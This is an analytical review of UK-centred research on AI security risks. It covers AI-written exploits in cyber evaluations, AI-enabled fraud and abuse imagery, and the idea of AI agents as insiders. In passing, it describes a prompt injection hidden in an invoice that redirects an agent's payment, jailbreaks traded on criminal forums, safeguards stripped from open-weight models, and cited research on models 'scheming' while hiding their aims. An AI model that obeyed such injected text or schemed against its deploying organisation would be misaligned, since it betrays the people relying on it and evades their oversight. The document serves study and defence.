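Mercer and Watson's evidence suggests that generative AI was not yet good enough at writing malicious code in mid-2024. Even if a new model could then write good malware by itself, the risk might hardly change at first, because criminals who were making more money from stolen passwords would have little reason to switch. The risk would rise sharply if a few groups showed that AI-written malware was profitable, particularly if many organisations were slow to patch their software. A warning based only on tests of the model would therefore come too early, and one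 based only on counts of attacks would come too late.

Most testing at the time covered only the model itself. CREST reports that 85.6% of evaluations covered capabilities, 5.3% how people interact with a system and 9.1% wider effects. These are the three layers of the sociotechnical evaluation that the 2023 report had recommended. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda similarly argued in February 2025 that cyber risk assessments should include how attackers adopt the technology and how much harm they could do with it.

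Some signs are easier to use than others. Testers can check whether a model writes working malware without help. Persuasiveness is harder to judge because it improves by degrees, and CREST's list doesn't include a level at which it becomes dangerous. Persuasion also has innocent uses in marketing and fundraising, so a more persuasive model isn't a warning sign in itself.

Later work on extremism doesn't show a clear turning point either. *When AI Agents Recruit*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that a lone extremist using AI agents as recruiters is no longer just a theoretical possibility. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* says AI makes it easier to research targets than a search engine does, but still describes its use to devise new methods of attack as theoretical. Neither point shows that more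 people have been radicalised or that more attacks have succeeded.

### DeepSeek R1 and smaller models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and anyone could download it. Mercer and two Turing colleagues wrote a quick assessment, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025). DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on, at about $5.6 million, roughly a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. Some people in the industry doubted the figure.

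The authors were more interested in how cheaply others could repeat the improvement. One method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek applied it to V3 without worked examples, and its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Researchers in Hong Kong then tried a similar method on a far smaller model with only 8,000 mathematics problems, and that model's score on the same competition rose from 16.7% to 33.3%.

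The other method was distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the reasoning that a large model writes out for many problems. DeepSeek found that this worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly to the small model. Some of its distilled models beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical tasks. One enthusiast got a distilled model to run, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card.

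Mercer and colleagues concluded that both methods "could change the risk threshold" for malicious cyber activity and disinformation, among other threats. A company that runs a large model on its own computers can watch for misuse and block it, but it can't do this once someone has downloaded a small model. If small models reason well, a malicious user gives up less capability by choosing one.

They wondered whether reinforcement learning would work as well for something like creative writing as it does for mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers. Hacking is closer to mathematics, since an exploit either works or it doesn't. Persuading someone to join an extremist group is much harder to mark, so the same methods may not raise all the risks in the 2024 paper equally.

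### The 2024 judgements against the evidence of 2026

Mercer and Watson described the models of their day accurately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI hacking skills since 2023. It wrote in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

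*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Mercer and Watson had found this ability missing. Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* quotes an earlier study in which teams of agents exploited such flaws after single agents had done poorly. Cooperation between agents was on the 2024 list of signs.

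Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but people were also searching much harder because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, which suggests that this part of the 2024 judgement was out of date before Mythos appeared.

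An experiment by Anthropic's own researchers avoids the main weakness of the GPT-4 study. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models recent security patches but no internet access, so the models could not look up the answers. A patch shows which code has changed, which can lead an attacker to the flaw. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It used 21 Windows patches to build eight more, which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine and cost about $2,000 each. The Windows flaws all dated from after the models' training data ended, so the model could not have remembered the answers either.

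The results also support Mercer and Watson's forecast that defenders would have less time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft issued the patch that would have stopped it. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in under an hour. Xiao and colleagues calculate that it would have finished all eight Windows exploits before Microsoft's automatic patching service had updated any of the computers in a typical organisation. However, they tested Firefox's JavaScript engine outside the full browser, and an attacker would still have to find targets and avoid detection.

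AISI built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and in later AISI tests a newer version completed it in six of ten. But the network had no active defenders, the model started with access to it, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. The tests therefore overturn the 2024 view of what models could do alone, but they don't settle Mercer and Watson's point about balancing stealth against function.

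In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its AI coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations. According to Nate's Newsletter, AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for only four to six decisions per target. This is good evidence about one well-resourced group, but it doesn't show how many ordinary criminals could do the same.

The 2024 paper's claims about the technology's limits have held up least well. Mercer and Watson wrote that reasoning and an understanding of context "cannot be fully realised with current transformer architectures", the design behind nearly all LLMs. They also reported that some experts thought GPT-4 might be near the limit of what the available training data allowed. Eight months later, Mercer's own paper described gains in reasoning by R1, which is a transformer. Reinforcement learning also weakens the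 argument about secret attack code, because a model that learns by trial and error depends less on having seen the best examples.

Open-weight models could spread such abilities beyond a few companies. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. But exploiting a flaw takes much more than recognising it, and Mythos Preview stood out for writing exploits.

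Safeguards make less difference once people can download a model. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that current models generally gave little practical help with complex crimes, but that open-weight models gave substantially more after further training removed their safeguards. Whichever model an attacker uses, the greatest danger is to systems that owners can't patch quickly. Xiao and colleagues name medical devices and industrial control systems among them.

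## Online crime and AI systems as insiders, 2025 onwards

In March 2025 CETaS published *AI and Serious Online Crime*, a study of how criminals use AI, which had been one of the main concerns of the 2023 report. Nothing in its published credits shows that Mercer worked on it. Lancaster University lists only one author, its own professor Joe Burton. The Stack, a technology news site, mentions four authors, and *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) credits the study to Burton, Ardi Janjeva, Simon Mosely and someone listed only as Alice.

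Burton and his co-authors thought that criminals were at an early stage of using AI but were adopting it quickly, particularly for financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. They spent four months consulting and interviewing people in government, industry and law enforcement in the UK and Europe, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*. Werner (2025), in *AI-Driven Crime Escalates in Scale and Sophistication, Warns UK Security Report*, also mentions "AI-driven simulations" but doesn't describe them, and the university doesn't mention them.

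One of the study's examples is a fraud in Hong Kong, where an employee transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior executives. Connor Jones of The Register adds that AI lets phishers write to victims in languages they barely know, without the spelling mistakes that used to give them away.

*AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, by Lawal and Jones, reports similar evidence from a workshop that CETaS helped to run that month. Romance scammers were using language models to try out different wordings and keep up conversations with several victims at once. One study collected 3,512 abuse images from a dark web forum, and assessors judged 90% of them realistic enough to fall under the same law as real photographs. These cases show that such crimes happen and can be very costly, but not what share of fraud or abuse involves AI.

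The study's main proposal, an AI Crime Taskforce inside the National Crime Agency (NCA), would help to fill that gap. The NCA leads the UK's work against serious and organised crime. According to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025), the Home Office would pay for the taskforce. It would collect data from police forces and keep a central database of AI tools that criminals misuse. It would also look for the points where criminals struggle to adopt AI, and work with industry and the security services to make adoption harder. The study also recommended that the AI Security Institute make fraud an immediate priority in its tests for misuse.

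The NCA told Jones that it welcomed the attention and would examine the recommendations closely, but didn't commit to any of them. It also told The Stack that one of its directors, Alex Murray, was already overseeing a strategy on the criminal use of AI.

### What the police and the criminals reported in 2026

A year later, Europol, the European Union's police agency, gave a fuller picture in *The evolving threat landscape* (2026). It called fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime. Fraud networks were using voice chatbots to screen large numbers of potential victims before a human caller took over, and generative AI to write the callers' scripts.

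Europol also described a subscription business that sold AI-generated abuse images to customers in 29 countries. In 2025 police identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests. Offenders often produce these images with offline models that they have trained on real abuse material, so no company can block the request. The 2023 report had asked the Home Office to settle the legal status of such models. Lawal and Jones note that by 2025 the government's Crime and Policing Bill contained provisions against using models optimised to create abuse material.

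Europol is less consistent about AI agents. It calls their use by criminals a "developing driver" in its chapter on fraud, but says in its outlook, without giving an example, that criminals have already begun using agents that can run entire operations with little or no human involvement. Its evidence comes mainly from investigations it supported in 2025 and is mostly qualitative, so it can't show how common any of this is.

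Hughes, Collier and Thomas looked instead at what criminals tell one another. They drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Up to mid-2026, they found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption. Forum members mostly used AI to scale up schemes that already made small profits, such as filling websites with articles to earn advertising money, running social media bots and conducting romance scams.

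Beginners gained little from AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts. From January 2026, many more forum members used Anthropic's Claude to write code, but beginners complained that they still couldn't produce anything useful. So far, this counts against Mercer and Watson's 2024 worry about unskilled attackers using AI. Hughes and colleagues also found some support for making adoption harder. After 2024, forum members complained that they could rarely find a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that worked for more than a week.

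Both accounts could be true. Anyone can join the forums, but Europol mostly investigates organised groups, which have more money and more reason to talk in private. AI could be helping those groups a great deal while making little difference to the average forum member.

### AI systems as insiders

In all these cases, outsiders use AI against their victims. Mercer's own work in 2025 concerned AI systems that an organisation has itself adopted. She and Paul Martin, a Distinguished Fellow at RUSI, wrote a short commentary on these systems, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, and a longer peer-reviewed article for the RUSI Journal.

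Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Trusting someone here means giving them access to something valuable, and an insider exploits that access, or intends to, for unauthorised purposes. A bank clerk who sells customers' details is an insider, unlike a burglar who steals them, because the bank gave the clerk access. They argue that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

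The risk is greater with agents than with ordinary chatbots. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead its users, but an agent may be able to read a company's email, pay its bills or change its software.

Such a system can become an insider if a hostile state or a criminal gang subverts it, perhaps with the help of their own AI. They could use prompt injection, for example by hiding an instruction in an invoice so that the agent paying it sends the money elsewhere.

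An AI system might also act against the organisation with no outside help. Martin and Mercer cite research showing that some existing models were capable of "scheming", which means deceptively pursuing illegitimate goals while hiding their real abilities and aims. They add that AI systems, like people, sometimes do harm unwittingly.

Unwitting harm fits the definition less well, because an employee who sends a file to the wrong address hasn't betrayed anyone in the ordinary sense. Investigators can ask a person about motives such as money or a grudge, but it is much harder to establish whether an AI system intended anything. An organisation would probably have to judge the system by what it did with its access.

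### Which safeguards carry over

Organisations usually manage the risk from human insiders through personnel security. They can screen people before trusting them, for example with background checks or security vetting. They can also continue to monitor people who have access, because someone who was trustworthy when hired may not stay that way. Both screening and monitoring depend on good governance and risk management.

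Martin and Mercer think that the same basic principles apply to AI. Their RUSI commentary doesn't spell out the equivalents, but an organisation could, for example, test an agent before deploying it, log what it does afterwards and make a named person responsible for its permissions. The 2023 report had already recommended recording every action and keeping a human in the loop. The comparison with staff adds a reason to keep checking a system after it has passed its tests.

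Martin and Mercer suggest that AI could also help with the screening and monitoring, by searching public data for warning signs about job applicants and detecting patterns that reveal insiders of either kind. However, a tool that watches everyone's activity needs very wide access, which would make it a valuable target for anyone who wanted an insider.

They acknowledge that personnel security, the field they are borrowing from, is "relatively underdeveloped" and that many of its practices have little solid evidence behind them. Some of the methods they would apply to AI may therefore not work very well even on people.

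### Where the comparison breaks down

The clearest difference that Martin and Mercer identify between human and AI insiders is that most AI systems can't attack a person or damage a building directly. They could still do so through, say, the control system of a power station, and robots are narrowing this difference. People and AI systems are also open to manipulation in different ways, and researchers understand the ways that work on AI less well. Security staff already struggle to recognise the early signs of a human insider, and they know even less about what to look for in an AI system.

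AI systems also differ from human insiders in other ways that matter for the safeguards. Vetting relies on a person's history, such as debts, convictions and references, which a newly released model lacks. Its developer can also change its behaviour with an update after it has passed every check. The threat of dismissal or prison, which deters many people, may have no effect on it. Thousands of organisations may use the same model, so an attacker who finds one weakness could exploit it in all of them, whereas a spy has to recruit employees individually.

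Some of the differences between AI and human insiders favour the defender. An organisation can put a model through thousands of trials, including attempts to tempt it into misconduct, which no employer could do to a job applicant. It can also record everything an agent does. Martin and Mercer predict that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones because they can take in more information and spot patterns in it better. But they don't weigh this against the defender's advantages, so their prediction is less certain than they make it sound.

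They also had little evidence from real cases when they wrote. They conclude that the risk is "here, now", but their one publicised example is a robot that "kidnapped" 12 other robots. They say cases were lacking because hardly anyone was looking for them, since security practitioners mostly weren't thinking about AI and AI experts mostly weren't thinking about insiders. That is plausible, but there would also be few cases if the risk were still small.

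In the journal article, Martin and Mercer go further and say there was no meaningful analysis of how AI and personnel security affect each other. The commentary acknowledges that AI researchers were already studying deceptive models, so the gap was mainly between AI researchers and personnel security professionals. Martin and Mercer's central recommendation is that the two groups work together.

### A personality test for simulated people

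Mercer also published an experiment in August 2025 that applied a method developed for humans to AI. She and her colleagues wanted to know whether characters played by a language model could replace human participants in social science, which would be cheaper than recruiting people. They do not connect the experiment with insider risk. Her co-author Daniel Martin is a different person from Paul Martin.

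They repeated the 2004 study behind HEXACO, a model of personality with six dimensions: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. In the original, 310 people rated how accurately each of 1,710 adjectives described them. The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together. For example, people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves sociable, which suggests both words reflect one underlying trait.

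For the new version, GPT-4 wrote 310 short biographies, each with a name, age, occupation, hobbies, two good points and one bad one. The mix of occupations roughly followed the 2021 census for England and Wales. GPT-4 then played each character and rated it on every adjective, giving a reason for each of the roughly 530,000 ratings. All the characters gave the same answer for seven of the adjectives, including "homicidal" and "sadistic", so the team left those out. They thought the model's safety training was the likely cause.

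### How far the human structure reappeared

The team looked for six factors, as in the human study, but only three were clear. They judged this by Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the words in a group consistently go together. Honesty-humility, extraversion and agreeableness scored between 0.91 and 0.97, though they appeared mainly as their opposites, such as dishonesty. The other three factors scored below zero, so their words didn't form coherent groups. Emotionality and conscientiousness were missing.

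The characters were also more uniform than people. The strongest link between a word and a factor was 0.91, compared with 0.66 in the human study.

The team had defined success as recovering at least extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. They managed this with seven factors, but ten gave the highest average alpha, 0.73. With ten factors, all six human dimensions appeared in some form. Emotionality split into separate factors for gender, sentimentality and anxiety, and the team named two new factors "Unheroic" and "Unartistic".

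The human structure only partly reappeared, and the case for ten factors isn't especially strong. The team chose ten after comparing every number from five to twelve, and one of the ten had an alpha of only 0.33.

The team next gave the same characters a standard 100-question HEXACO questionnaire and compared the results with their adjective ratings. The average correlation, ignoring the sign, was 0.765, where 1 is a perfect match. They then had other models answer the questionnaire as the characters. The figure was about 0.75 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.72 for Microsoft's Phi-4, but only 0.22 for a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2.

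This suggests that the personalities came largely from the biographies and weren't just a quirk of GPT-4. But the models' results aren't fully independent evidence, because Microsoft distilled Phi-4 from GPT-4 and all the models may have learned similar stereotypes from their training data.

### Why the biographies mattered so much

An earlier set of characters shows how fragile the result was. GPT-4 had invented them with less guidance, and they included 20 architects, 20 entrepreneurs and 15 graphic designers. They gave identical answers on 44 adjectives, compared with seven in the later set, and no honesty factor appeared. This was most likely because GPT-4 had given them only mild faults, such as poor time management. It had similarly tended to make everyone in Willowbrook cheerful. When the team made sure that the biographies included real faults, honesty became one of the strongest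 factors.

The team also checked whether the characters contradicted themselves, using 342 pairs of opposites such as "kind" and "unkind". The average consistency was 0.812 on a scale from 0 to 1, and characters with longer biographies tended to be more consistent. Some failures came from rigid ideas about gender. Nearly all the male characters rejected both "ladylike" and "unladylike", apparently because they took neither word to apply to men. Characters also contradicted themselves to look good, accepting "impressionable" because it suggested openness to new ideas and "unimpressionable" because it suggested firmness.

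Mercer and colleagues concluded that it isn't meaningful to say a language model has a personality. In their view, the characters reproduce stereotypes from the training data, such as the introverted software engineer, and often leave out the experiences that shape real people. For example, a character who works in healthcare might never mention the Covid-19 pandemic. They also thought standard personality tests were unsuitable for language models because the tests assume a stable identity and an ability to introspect.

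All the results concern what the characters said about themselves. The authors cite an earlier study in which simulated people answered a personality test and took risks much as humans do, but made different choices in ethical dilemmas. They leave to later research the question of whether an agent's apparent personality can predict what it will do.
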